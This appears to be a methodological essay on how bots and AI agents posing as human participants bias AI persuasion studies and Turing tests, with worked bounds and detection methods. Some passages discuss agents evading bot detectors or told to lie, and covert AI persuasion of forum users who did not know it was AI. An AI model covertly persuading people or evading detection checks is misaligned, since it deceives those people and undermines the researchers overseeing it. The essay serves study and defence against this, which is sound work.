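| Everything, and it ignores all persuasion | Shrinks | Shrinks in proportion |
| The weekly chats, while the person answers the final survey | Shrinks | Stays the same |
| Everything, but it doesn't remember the weekly chats | Shrinks | May grow |

Bots that ignore all persuasion can't explain the gap, because they leave the ratio between the two effects unchanged.

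People who automated only the weekly chats would have missed the covert arguments, but they would still have read the open argument in the final survey. To see how common they would have to be, suppose that covert persuasion works as well as an open conversation on anyone who reads it. If a share *a* of participants automated their chats, the measured covert effect would be:

(1 − *a*) × 0.36 = 0.034

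This gives *a* = 91%. The required share is somewhat lower after adjusting for people whom the covert arguments never reached. Assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of participants who had at least one conversation with the intended argument. With this adjustment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the argument reached. For automation to explain the rest of the gap, 81% of those people would need to have left their chats to software.

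More realistic levels of automation would change little. If 20% of participants had automated their chats, the covert effect on everyone else would be about 0.043 SD. If half had, it would be 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open effect. A difference is also to be expected because the covert conversations contained less about basic income. Sentences mentioning it totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

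An agent that does every part of the study is a more serious problem, because it can shrink one measured effect while inflating the other. If it starts each session without any memory of earlier ones, the covert arguments would not affect its answers to the final survey. The open argument, however, would be part of the same session as the survey and could change those answers a great deal.

If 10% of participants used such agents, and the open conversation moved each agent by 1 SD, the effects on people would be 0.038 SD for covert persuasion and 0.29 SD for the open conversation. The ratio would fall from about 11 to about 8. The two effects on people would be equal only if about a third of participants were such agents. That seems unlikely in a study that allowed one account per invited voter, but much less unlikely than 91%. The open conversations took place inside the final survey, so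 their transcripts would be a good place to look for agents.

### Signs that people read the chats

An earlier test on the same platform is the best evidence that many participants read their conversations. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot hidden instructions either to argue that social media is beneficial or to give a balanced account.

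The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD in that week's survey and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. By the final survey, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. If 90% of participants had automated these chats and answered the survey themselves, the effect on the remaining 10% would have had to be 1.7 SD, almost five times the effect of the open conversation about basic income, so automation on that scale is very unlikely. But the test took place before the quota of ten conversations a week was introduced, and the quota may have led more people to automate.

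Participants also noticed the covert persuasion to some extent. The covert group was more likely than the control group to agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). Participants would have had to look at the replies to notice the persuasion or the bias.

The timing of the effect also fits human readers. About a quarter of those who answered the final survey had, in the previous 24 hours, had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income. The covert effect in this group was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall effect, as one would expect if people read the argument and then gradually forgot it. But the researchers chose this comparison after the experiment, and people who had such conversations just before the survey may differ from other respondents.

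Participants who had more conversations where basic income could be brought up were far more likely to encounter the argument, but there was no clear sign that it persuaded them more. This result is harder to interpret. It could mean that the busiest accounts were automated, or that a brief mention persuades almost nobody, however often it comes up. The second explanation fits better with the finding that the covert effect was larger among the people who had used the platform most before the experiment.

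### Did identified voters respond differently from a panel?

Before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued against participants' views of basic income shifted those views by 0.56 SD when the chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. Both effects are well above the 0.36 SD among the voters.

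There were probably too few bots on Prolific to explain the difference. The voters' results imply that one SD was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so the largest possible change, from one end to the other, was about 2.9 SD. If answers varied about as much on Prolific and the people there moved by 0.36 SD, a sample with 3.7% bots, all moving by that maximum, would show an effect of 0.45 SD. Under the same assumptions, an effect of 0.56 SD would require at least about 8% bots, and 0.82 SD at least about 18%.

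Differences between the people are a more likely explanation for the smaller effect among the voters. The voters had already answered questions about basic income for weeks, which may have made their opinions firmer. Prolific participants take many studies, so they may be quicker to guess what a researcher hopes to find. A smaller effect in an identified sample therefore doesn't show that identification removed bots.

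### Comparing ways to identify people

Identity checks differ in what they establish and whom they exclude. Most don't stop a participant from handing the account to an agent afterward.

| Safeguard | What it shows | Cost to privacy and representativeness | Can an agent take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie at sign-up | A real person opened the account | Requires sensitive documents; loses people who lack ID or won't share it | Yes |
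| Video call | A person was present during the call | Reveals the person's face; loses people without a camera or the time | Yes, after the call |
| Supervised session in person | A person gave the answers | Ends anonymity toward staff; loses people who can't travel | Not during the session |
| Letter to a randomly chosen address | The invitation went to a real household | Links answers to an address; many people ignore the letter | Yes |
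| Code emailed to a listed voter | Someone with access to the voter's email joined | Links answers to a voter record; loses people who aren't registered or gave no email | Yes |
| Automated check during the survey | The session doesn't look automated | Records device and behavior; may reject people who use assistive software | Yes, if it avoids detection |
| Personhood credential | The account belongs to someone who passed an earlier check | Can hide the person's name; loses people without a credential | Yes |

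*Government ID* limits how many accounts one person can run, but it does little to stop someone from automating their own account. A second selfie just before the final survey would show that the account holder was still involved, but they could then let an agent answer the questions.

Video calls can reveal fraud that a document check would miss. For example, CloudResearch's interviewers saw the same faces on different calls. Interviewing thousands of participants would be expensive, so researchers might call only a random sample. They would then have to decide how to treat people who don't answer, who could be fraudsters or could just dislike video calls.

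*In-person sessions* are the only option in the table that lets researchers watch participants answer. In a study like the one by Velez and colleagues, supervising the final survey would prevent AI agents from answering it, but would not show who had read the eight weeks of conversations at home. Supervising those conversations too would turn the field study into a laboratory experiment.

*Address-based sampling*, which invites people by letter, keeps fraudsters from volunteering, as the emailed codes do. Letters can also reach many people whom an email list misses. In Florida, only 26% of the registered voters on the researchers' list had an email address on file. Neither method confirms who responds, and either can produce an unrepresentative sample if few people respond.

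Automated checks of the session itself are a useful addition to an identity check at sign-up because they can catch an agent using a verified person's account. In an eight-week study, they would have to run during the weekly chats as well as the final survey, which means recording much more of what participants do.

A strict identity check can also distort a result more than the bots it removes would. Suppose half of the public would show an ID to join a study and half would refuse. A message moves the first half by 6 points and the second half by 12, so its average effect is 9 points. A study that requires ID would measure 6 points. If a study without the requirement attracted both halves equally, but 5% of its participants were bots that ignore the message, it would measure 8.55 points. Nobody knows whether people who refuse ID checks are easier or harder to persuade, so researchers can't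 assume the stricter study is more accurate.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a proposed form of digital proof that someone is a real person. It would let people prove this to a website without giving their name. Designs differ, but a typical one would work in three steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might examine a document or scan part of the body, such as the iris.
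2. The applicant's phone stores a secret key that the issuer has approved.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds an approved key without revealing which one. It also creates a code that stays the same on that website but differs on every other.

The code would let a researcher link a person's answers before and after a treatment and stop that person from joining twice. The researcher would not learn the person's name, and two websites could not tell from their codes that they had the same visitor. A study would have to accept credentials from only one issuer, or from issuers that check with each other, because someone with two credentials could otherwise join twice.

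Credentials could be especially useful in covert field studies, where researchers can't ask for an ID without revealing the experiment. If a forum already required a credential to open an account, every poster would have passed the check before the study began. If credentials were optional, the forum could mark the accounts that had one, and researchers could analyze only those. But people who chose to get a credential might differ from other users, and the forum might lose members who valued anonymity or didn't trust the issuer.

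Credentials would make large groups of fake accounts much more expensive, because each account would need a different person's credential. People could still sell or lend theirs, as they already do with survey accounts. Storing the key on a phone that requires a fingerprint would make lending less convenient, but the owner could unlock the phone and then let an agent take over. On r/ChangeMyView, a credential could show that a person was responsible for the account that awarded a delta, but an agent could still have read the argument and written the explanation of why it was convincing.

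## What changes when the test is of social skill?

Some evaluations test whether an AI system can pass as a person, cooperate with people or build a relationship with them. Bots bias these tests differently from persuasion studies. In a persuasion study, a bot that ignores the message makes the AI look less capable than it is. In many tests of social skill, though, the AI succeeds if people treat it as they would a human or can't tell the difference, so a bot that answers at random makes the AI look more capable.

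### How noise looks like success

The best-known test of this kind is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then picks the one they think is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell the two apart, meaning they pick it about half the time.

Suppose human judges mistake an AI for the person 20% of the time, a clear failure. If a fifth of the judges are instead bots that guess at random, the measured rate rises to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. The calculation is the same weighted average as in a persuasion study, but here the bots move the result toward the pass mark.

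Bots can also replace the people competing with the AI. Suppose a fifth of the competitors are bots, as are a fifth of the judges. If the bot competitors seem as human as the AI does, even a careful judge can only guess which is human. The judge and the competitor would both be human in 64% of games, so the measured rate would be 0.64 × 20% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 31%.

In a test of cooperation, people are partners instead of judges. If they cooperate with human partners in 60% of rounds and with an AI in 40%, the gap is 20 points. The measured gap shrinks to 16 points if a fifth of the supposedly human partners are bots that people treat like the AI.

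A test of relationship-building might count how many users come back. Suppose 30% of the human users still talk to a companion chatbot after a month, but 10% of the original users were scripts that log in every day. The measured retention rate would be 37%, and more than a quarter of the remaining users would be bots.

### Students and paid participants as judges

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results they first released in 2025. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the person competing with the AI. The researchers instructed some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang.

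The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges weren't just guessing. The table shows how often judges picked each AI as the human. The last column gives the Prolific rate calculated on the assumption that 29% of those judges guessed at random and the rest judged like the students.

| AI | Students | Prolific | Students plus 29% random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
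| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 64% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 47% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 34% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 26% |

The Prolific judges picked every AI as the human more often than the students did. If 29% of the Prolific judges had guessed at random, that would explain the differences for ELIZA and GPT-4o, which are small enough to be chance anyway. It would explain less than half of the rise for LLaMa and GPT-4.5 without a persona, and almost none of the rise with one. Random guesses pull every rate toward 50%, so they would have lowered GPT-4.5's 69% and left LLaMa's 45% below 50%, but LLaMa's rate rose to 65%.

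Bots that prefer machine-written text could produce that rise only if they made up 35% of the Prolific judges and picked LLaMa every time. Evidence from survey panels suggests that at most a few percent of Prolific participants were agents. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with each other. The students could ask about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

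The university students are a partial check on whether the judges were real people. They took part for course credit, so few people would have had a reason to sign up with fake accounts. GPT-4.5 still fooled the students more often than not, which makes it very unlikely that bots on Prolific created the main result. However, a student could have let software play for them, and the groups differed in age, with an average of 21 for the students and 39 for the Prolific participants.

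The results for the models without a persona differed between the two groups. Among students, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both did significantly worse than 50%. On Prolific, neither did, so both passed by the usual standard. But GPT-4.5's 42% on Prolific came from 76 games, and the same rate over 300 games would have been a clear failure. If an AI passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, a small sample can help it pass, and so can random guessing.

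ELIZA's low scores limit how many judges could have been guessing at random. If every other judge had spotted ELIZA every time, guessers could have made up at most 55% of the Prolific judges. That limit is loose, but a later Prolific study with 15-minute conversations gives a tighter one of 34%, because judges there picked ELIZA as the human only 17% of the time. They picked GPT-5 with a persona in 59% of games and LLaMa with a persona in 56%. Random guessing can't raise a rate above 50%, so any guessers would have made GPT-5 look less convincing than it was.

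This check works only for judges. If an AI agent replaces the person competing with ELIZA, the judge will probably still choose the agent, and the researchers will record a correct answer. To rule this out, they would also need to verify the people competing with the AI.

### Judges who are wrong for a reason

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that if it does, the experiment was not performed correctly. Such a result is a good reason to examine the judges, but it could also occur because, as Jones and Bergen point out, judges compare each conversation with their own idea of how humans and AI systems write, and that idea can be wrong.

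A Finnish experiment supports this explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with 36 people from a university's participant database. They had predicted that judges would do better than chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

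On its own, this result is weak evidence that the model is indistinguishable from a Finn. With so few judges, it is also consistent with people being right about two-thirds of the time. The study reports no comparison with a program that is easy to detect, such as ELIZA, and Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the score can't show whether the model imitated well or the judges judged poorly.

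In 23 judgments, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Two of those judgments were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Random guessing would have produced about as many right judgments as wrong ones, so these judges were apparently reading the answers and relying on a misleading clue.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges fail because the texts are alike or because the judges miss real differences. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers and had to pick out either the human one or the AI one. GPT models judged pairs too.

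The texts differed enough that a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. The table shows how well the judges identified the human answer. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a negative score means the judges were wrong more often than right.

| Answers to tell apart | Human judges | GPT judges |
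|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4 | 1.10 | −1.11 (GPT-4) |
| Human and GPT-5 | 0.27 | 2.01 (GPT-5) |

People had become much worse at finding the human answer, although most of the evidence was still in the text. As judges, GPT-4 tended to mistake its own longer answers for human ones, while GPT-5 did far better than people. Bots among the judges in a Turing test could therefore bias the result in ways other than guessing at random. Bots running on a model like GPT-4 could push the AI's pass rate above 50%, while those running on one like GPT-5 could make a convincing AI fail.

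### Working with undisclosed AI

Most Turing tests tell judges to look for a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 Prolific participants worked in groups of three without being told that some teammates might be AI. The groups spent ten minutes chatting about a shared task, such as inventing a movie plot. Afterward, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or whether they weren't sure.

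Participants identified 32% of their AI teammates as AI, but also said the same of 28% of their human teammates. Asking only about the AI teammates would have shown that most went undetected, but would have missed that people were almost as suspicious of each other.

Bots among the judges probably don't explain this failure. If people had been 30 points more likely to suspect an AI than a human, 86% of the judges would have had to ignore the difference to shrink the gap to 4 points. Participants also rated AI teammates instructed to be supportive at 5.8 for supportiveness on a seven-point scale, and those instructed to disagree at 4.5. Someone clicking at random would not make that distinction, although an AI agent could.

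Participants trusted human teammates slightly more than AI ones (5.5 and 5.2), but supportive AI teammates scored 5.6. The AI's manner affected trust more than whether a teammate was human or AI. The human teammates were Prolific participants, and the paper's description of recruitment includes safeguards against taking part twice but no check for automation. Any bots among them would have made the human and AI scores more alike.

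Researchers can remove most doubt about who their judges are by recruiting people they know. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the task was to imitate one of the paper's authors, and the judges were that author's friends and colleagues. The AI system could draw on ten years of the author's messages. Judges picked the real author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, judges picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the 13 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, so Wellyanto and colleagues treat the figures as suggestive.

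Another way to check that judges are paying attention is to see whether they improve with practice, since random guessers wouldn't. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students voted on which players in a live game were AI. Their odds of being right were about 50% higher on the second day.

### Communities with a known mix

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) reports an early test of whether people can spot AI accounts in a social network. The researchers set up a private server with Mastodon, an open-source alternative to Twitter, and created 30 bot accounts by giving ten personas to each of three models: GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. The bots and students discussed news about global politics in three rounds of four days each. Only 26 students filled the 36 human places, because some took part twice. The students had to play assigned personas, which probably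 made them harder to tell from the bots.

The students knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many. After each round, they looked at a sample of accounts and selected the ones they thought were bots. The published figures imply that about 70% of the accounts in the sample were bots, and that the students flagged about 23% of the bots and 9% of the people. They had some ability to tell them apart but were reluctant to call anyone a bot. As a result, they classified only 42% of the accounts correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin, while someone with no ability could have scored about 70% by flagging every account.

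This reanalysis is possible only because the researchers knew whether each account was a person or a bot. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) also knew this when they studied how people and bots influence each other in *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*. Groups of six spent an hour in one-on-one chats about which diet best balances nutrition and the climate. Some groups were all students, some were all bots, and some had three of each. After each chat, both participants could change their opinion.

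| Who could change their mind | Partner | Changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Student in an all-student group | Student | 12.8% |
| Student in a mixed group | Student | 15.6% |
| Student in a mixed group | Bot | 3.0% |
| Bot in a mixed group | Student | 32.1% |
| Bot in a mixed group | Bot | 25.7% |

Participants in the mixed groups, counting both students and bots, changed their minds after 20% of chats, compared with 12.8% in the all-student groups. An observer who didn't know which participants were bots would have wrongly concluded that people in the mixed groups were more open to persuasion. The students in those groups changed their minds only 6% of the time. Newer models may persuade people much better than these early ones did, but the same mistake could happen with any model that switches positions more readily than people do.

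On an open forum, nobody has a list of which accounts are bots. The Zurich team reported that users of r/ChangeMyView never suggested that the team's comments came from AI. That doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody asked the users to judge the accounts, and nobody knows how often they would have suspected a real person of being a bot.

Even a controlled test can have this uncertainty if it takes its human examples from an open community. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real Reddit threads with AI-generated ones and failed to pick the human conversation 39% of the time. If bots had written a tenth of the "human" threads and participants could only guess on those, the failure rate on the others would be about 38%. The error is small because the result was fairly close to chance. If participants had failed only 10% of the time overall, the same share of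 bot-written threads would have caused half of their mistakes.

Researchers studying an open community could add accounts whose identity they know, such as several verified people and a few crude bots, and ask users to judge them alongside the AI under test. If users can't tell the crude bots from the verified people, their failure to spot the AI is little evidence of its social skill.

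## What can the analysis recover if bots remain?

Researchers who can't identify every bot in a study can still calculate a range that must contain the human effect if they know an upper limit on the share of bots in the sample. The range is often narrow enough to confirm a large effect, but rarely a small one. Researchers more often remove suspicious participants, which can make the estimate worse if the suspicion is based on something participants did after the treatment.

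### Removing participants after the treatment

Suppose a study contains no bots. Half of the 1,000 people in each group support a policy. A chatbot argues for the policy with the treated group and discusses gardening with the control group, and nobody changes their mind. Opponents of the policy find the arguments tiresome, so many of them paste in replies from another chatbot. Supporters enjoy the conversation and rarely do so. The researchers then remove everyone who pasted text into the chat, because they suspect those people of being bots.

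| | Treated supporters | Treated opponents | Control supporters | Control opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Removed | 50 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Remaining | 450 | 350 | 400 | 400 |

Support is now 56% in the treated group and 50% in the control group, so the study reports a 6-point effect that doesn't exist. Comparing the removal rates would not reveal the problem, because the check removed 200 people from each group.

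Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that dropping people who fail a check can bias the result even when failure rates are equal across groups. In their example, the treatment has no effect and two-thirds of each group pass the check, but outcomes among those who pass differ by 50 percentage points between the groups. They also repeated an experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons lab, using 2,733 participants, and found that groups with similar failure rates differed in who failed. After one version of the scenario, 6.4% of participants failed a question about what they had read, and 25% of those who failed were women. After another version, 7.5% failed, and 64% of them were women.

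This bias can reverse an effect. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) described a Colorado judge to about 1,200 people and told a randomly chosen group of them that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who afterward placed the judge's ideology close to their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were more conservative in the treated group than in the control group.

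Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments from leading political science journals and found that about a quarter had dropped participants for reasons the treatment could have influenced.

Researchers can make the same mistake in field studies by analyzing only the people who reply. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from people with Latino names. Because the names affected who replied, comparing the friendliness of the replies would mean comparing two different sets of officials. A forum study that compares the tone of users' replies to AI and human comments has the same flaw.

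Both teams recommend running checks before the treatment. Velez and colleagues did this with their activity requirement, first selecting the 3,196 people who had used their chatbot enough during the first four weeks and then assigning them to groups. An early check still changes whom the result describes, because it excludes any people who fail it.

A check during or after the treatment is safe only if the treatment can't affect who passes. A browser fingerprint recorded on the first page meets that condition, but typing rhythm in a persuasive chat doesn't.

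Researchers should also choose the exclusion rule before they see any results. The survey by Rilla and colleagues contained 16 checks, and there are 65,535 ways to choose which of them to use. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could find one that happened to enlarge the effect.

An early check can't catch a person who passes it and then hands the survey to an AI agent. Later checks can help estimate how often this happened. Researchers can keep the suspicious participants in the main comparison and use the estimated bot share to calculate how much bots could have changed the result.

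### Worst-case bounds

*Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows what can be learned from a dataset when an unknown part of it is wrong. The method needs an upper limit on the share of bad data, but no information about what the bad data look like.

Suppose 60% of the treated group and 39% of the control group answer yes to a question, and 10% of each group are bots. In a treated group of 100, if all 10 bots said yes, 50 of the 90 people did (55.6%). If no bots said yes, 60 of the 90 people did (66.7%). The same calculation for the control group gives a range of 32.2% to 43.3%.

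The human effect is smallest, at 55.6 − 43.3 = 12.2 points, if every treated bot said yes and every control bot said no. It is largest, at 66.7 − 32.2 = 34.4 points, if every treated bot said no and every control bot said yes. Both differences were calculated before rounding.

In general, if *q* is the share of a group that says yes and π is the bot share, the share of people who say yes lies between:

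(*q* − π) / (1 − π) and *q* / (1 − π)

Write Δ for the measured effect, which is *q* in the treated group minus *q* in the control group. Subtracting the control group's highest value from the treated group's lowest gives the smallest possible human effect, and the reverse gives the largest:

smallest human effect = (Δ − π) / (1 − π)

largest human effect = (Δ + π) / (1 − π)

The smallest value is above zero only if Δ is larger than π. When a study finds a positive effect, researchers can therefore be sure that the effect on people is positive only if the measured effect, in percentage points, exceeds the percentage of bots. The table applies this to the two effects on voting that Velez and colleagues estimated, 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation and 1 point for eight weeks of covert argument.

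| Bot share | Human effect if Δ is 21 points | Human effect if Δ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.2 to 22.2 | 0 to 2.0 |
| 3.7% | 18.0 to 25.6 | −2.8 to 4.9 |
| 10% | 12.2 to 34.4 | −10.0 to 12.2 |
| 20% | 1.3 to 51.3 | −23.8 to 26.3 |

With 10% bots, the direction of the 21-point effect on people would still be clear, but the direction of the 1-point effect would not. This comparison leaves out chance variation. The 95% confidence interval for the larger effect runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points, so its direction would remain clear up to a bot share of almost 17%. The interval for the smaller effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its direction would be uncertain even without bots.

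The formulas can give impossible answers when the outcome is rare, because they don't keep each group's share between 0 and 100%. If 3% of the treated group and 1% of the control group click on a link, and 10% of each group are bots, the formulas put the human effect between −8.9 and 13.3 points. But at most 3.3% of the humans in the treated group and 1.1% of those in the control group can have clicked, so the effect must be between −1.1 and 3.3 points.

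When the outcome is an average on a scale, researchers can find the limits of the effect on people by trimming the data. Discarding the highest 10% of the treated group's answers gives the lowest possible average among treated people. Discarding the lowest 10% of the control group's answers gives the highest possible average among control people. The first average minus the second is the smallest possible effect on people.

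All of these limits apply only to the people who answered for themselves. A study of voters may also want to include participants who let an agent answer for them, but the data contain the agent's answers instead of their opinions. Horowitz and Manski derive a wider range for such cases. The share of yes answers in each group could be wrong by up to π in either direction, so the effect lies between Δ − 2π and Δ + 2π. With 10% bots, the 21-point effect could be anywhere from 1 to 41 points.

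### Narrowing the range with assumptions

The worst case requires every bot to answer yes in one group and no in the other, a bot effect of 100 points. Researchers who think this is unrealistic can assume a smaller bot effect and use:

human effect = (Δ − π × bot effect) / (1 − π)

For example, researchers might assume that the treatment moves bots 0 to 50 points in the intended direction. If 10% of the sample are bots, the 21-point effect corresponds to a human effect of 17.8 to 23.3 points. The 1-point effect still corresponds to a human effect anywhere from −4.4 to 1.1 points.

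Language models tend to exaggerate effects, which is some support for assuming that bots move in the same direction as people, only further. But in the project by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions (differences in an effect between groups or conditions), a lower share than for main effects. The assumption is therefore less risky for claims about a message's average effect than for claims that it persuades one group more than another.

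Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). Researchers can report the worst-case range first, and then the narrower range under each added assumption, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they accept.

### Using a detector with known error rates

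A bot detector can narrow the range without any assumptions about how bots respond. Suppose 10% of 1,000 participants are bots, and before the treatment a detector flags 80% of the bots and 5% of the people.

| | Bots | People | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The researchers keep everyone and measure the treatment's effect separately in the two rows. Each result is a weighted average of the same two unknowns:

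flagged effect = 0.36 × human effect + 0.64 × bot effect

unflagged effect = 0.977 × human effect + 0.023 × bot effect

Two equations with two unknowns have one solution:

human effect = 1.037 × unflagged effect − 0.037 × flagged effect

bot effect = 1.583 × flagged effect − 0.583 × unflagged effect

If 64% of flagged participants and 2.3% of the rest are bots, the analysis can estimate the effects on people and bots separately. For example, if the effect is 35.6 points among flagged participants and 10.9 among the rest, the effect is about 10 points for people and 50 for bots. If bots make up 10% of the whole sample, the analysis would have shown an effect of 14 points without this separation.

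The flagged group is small, so chance variation affects its result more. An error of 20 points in that group changes the estimate of the human effect by only 0.7 points, but the estimate of the bot effect is much less reliable.

The solution is correct only under four assumptions:

- The treatment doesn't influence who gets flagged.
- The detector's error rates are the same in this sample as in the test that measured them.
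- People whom the detector flags respond to the treatment like other people.
- Bots that the detector misses respond like the bots it catches.

Running the detector before the treatment ensures that the first assumption holds. The third could fail if, for instance, the detector mostly flags people who use AI to write. The fourth is doubtful because a bot that evades detection may run on a better model. Researchers can avoid relying on this assumption by applying the worst-case formula only to unflagged participants, of whom just 2.3% are bots.

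If the unflagged participants showed an effect of 21 points, the effect on people would be between 19.2 and 23.8 points, compared with 12.2 to 34.4 without the detector. The narrower range applies only to the 95% of people whom the detector didn't flag. If the unflagged participants showed an effect of 1 point, the effect on people would be between −1.3 and 3.4 points, so it could be negative. The detector would have to catch more than 91% of the bots to rule that out.

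*Identification and estimation of bounds on school performance measures* (Dominitz and Sherman, 2006) addresses a similar problem, in which school test scores might not be valid for every student. It divides the scores into two sets, one more likely to be valid than the other, and uses both to calculate bounds on school performance.

The second assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose the detector catches only 40% of the bots, but the researchers believe it catches 80%. If 10% of participants are bots, it will flag 8.5% of the sample, and the researchers will conclude that only 4.7% are bots. If the true human effect is 10 points and the bot effect is 50, their corrected estimate will be 12.2 points, which removes less than half of the error in the uncorrected estimate of 14.

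Mistakes of this size are plausible because the hidden instruction that worked for Rilla and colleagues caught every run of some agents and none of others. Its sensitivity therefore depends on which agents are in the study.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, who gave a video attention check to Prolific participants and ran 240 trials with AI agents. 98% of the participants and 17% of the agents passed. If the same rates held in a sample with 10% bots, about 1.9% of those who passed would be bots. Some participants who failed may have been bots, so the check may reject slightly fewer than 2% of people. But agents that process video better than the ones tested would pass more often.

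### Running labeled agents through the study

Researchers can test a detector's sensitivity by sending their own agents through the study and counting how many the detector flags. They randomly assign the agents to the treated and control groups as if they were participants, and label them for removal before the main analysis. This also shows how the treatment changes the agents' answers, so it tests the assumptions about both sensitivity and the bot effect.

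Suppose three agents move by 5, 20 and 60 points in response to a message. If 10% of the real sample were bots that behaved like one of these agents and the measured effect was 21 points, the human effect would be 22.8, 21.1 or 16.7 points, depending on the agent. The conclusion that the message persuades people would hold in all three cases. The test is affordable, since 100 runs of the most expensive set-up that Rilla and colleagues tried would cost $181.

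The analysis fails if the bots in the sample differ from the researchers' own. Xu and Malkin warn that the agents they tested may not behave like the ones real participants use, because a participant could write a more detailed prompt or tell the agent to lie. Their Claude agent left optional comments at the end of the survey in 6 of 35 cases, often praising the survey or saying that an AI had filled it in. Most people skipped the question or wrote something short. A detector that looked for such comments would catch some of the researchers' agents but probably miss agents whose users were trying to hide them.

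Rilla and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They did not train their models on human answers or adapt them to evade the checks, as a determined fraudster might. The test is more demanding if it uses several models with several prompts, including some that tell the agent to avoid detection. Researchers should then report the lowest sensitivity as well as the average.

Researchers can't use labeled agents to measure the false-positive rate, because that is how often real people are flagged as bots. The agents also reach the survey through a link from the researchers, so researchers can't use them to test whether a panel's sign-up checks would have kept them out. On a public forum, the agents would deceive real users and could influence them, so researchers would have to run them on a private copy of the site.

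### Giving verified people the same treatment

A verified subsample is a smaller group of participants whom the researchers know to be human and who receive the same treatment. Researchers can use it to test whether the effect in the full sample is an effect on people. If a message moves the full sample by 21 points and the verified group by 3, something other than persuasion of ordinary participants may be producing the larger figure.

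For this comparison to work, the researchers should choose the subsample at random from the main sample before the treatment, because people who volunteer for verification may be unusually trusting or have more free time. The researchers also have to confirm that each person answers without an AI agent. An ID check can't do this, so in practice they need a supervised session.

Small groups make the comparison imprecise. With 200 verified people in each group and about half of them answering yes, the margin of error for the effect is about 10 points. A study this size can distinguish a 21-point effect from zero, but not from a 15-point effect. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 19,000 verified people in each group.

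Some of those selected will refuse to come. For studies with missing answers, Montgomery and colleagues suggest following up some of the missing participants and then calculating the largest and smallest effects that the remaining gaps allow. Suppose 80% of the selected participants attend and the effect among them is 21 points. If the other 20% are all people, and nothing is known about how they would answer, the average effect across everyone selected lies between:

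0.8 × 21 − 20 = −3.2 points and 0.8 × 21 + 20 = 36.8 points

The direction of the effect would be secure only if fewer than about 17% refused. This is a strict standard, because some who refuse may be bots, whose answers don't matter to the study.

The effect can also differ between the two samples for reasons other than bots. People probably read more carefully when a researcher is in the room, which could make a message more persuasive to them. They may also be less willing to admit to an unpopular opinion. A similar effect in both samples is good evidence that bots didn't create it. If the effects differ, the researchers need to find out why.

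### Tipping-point plots

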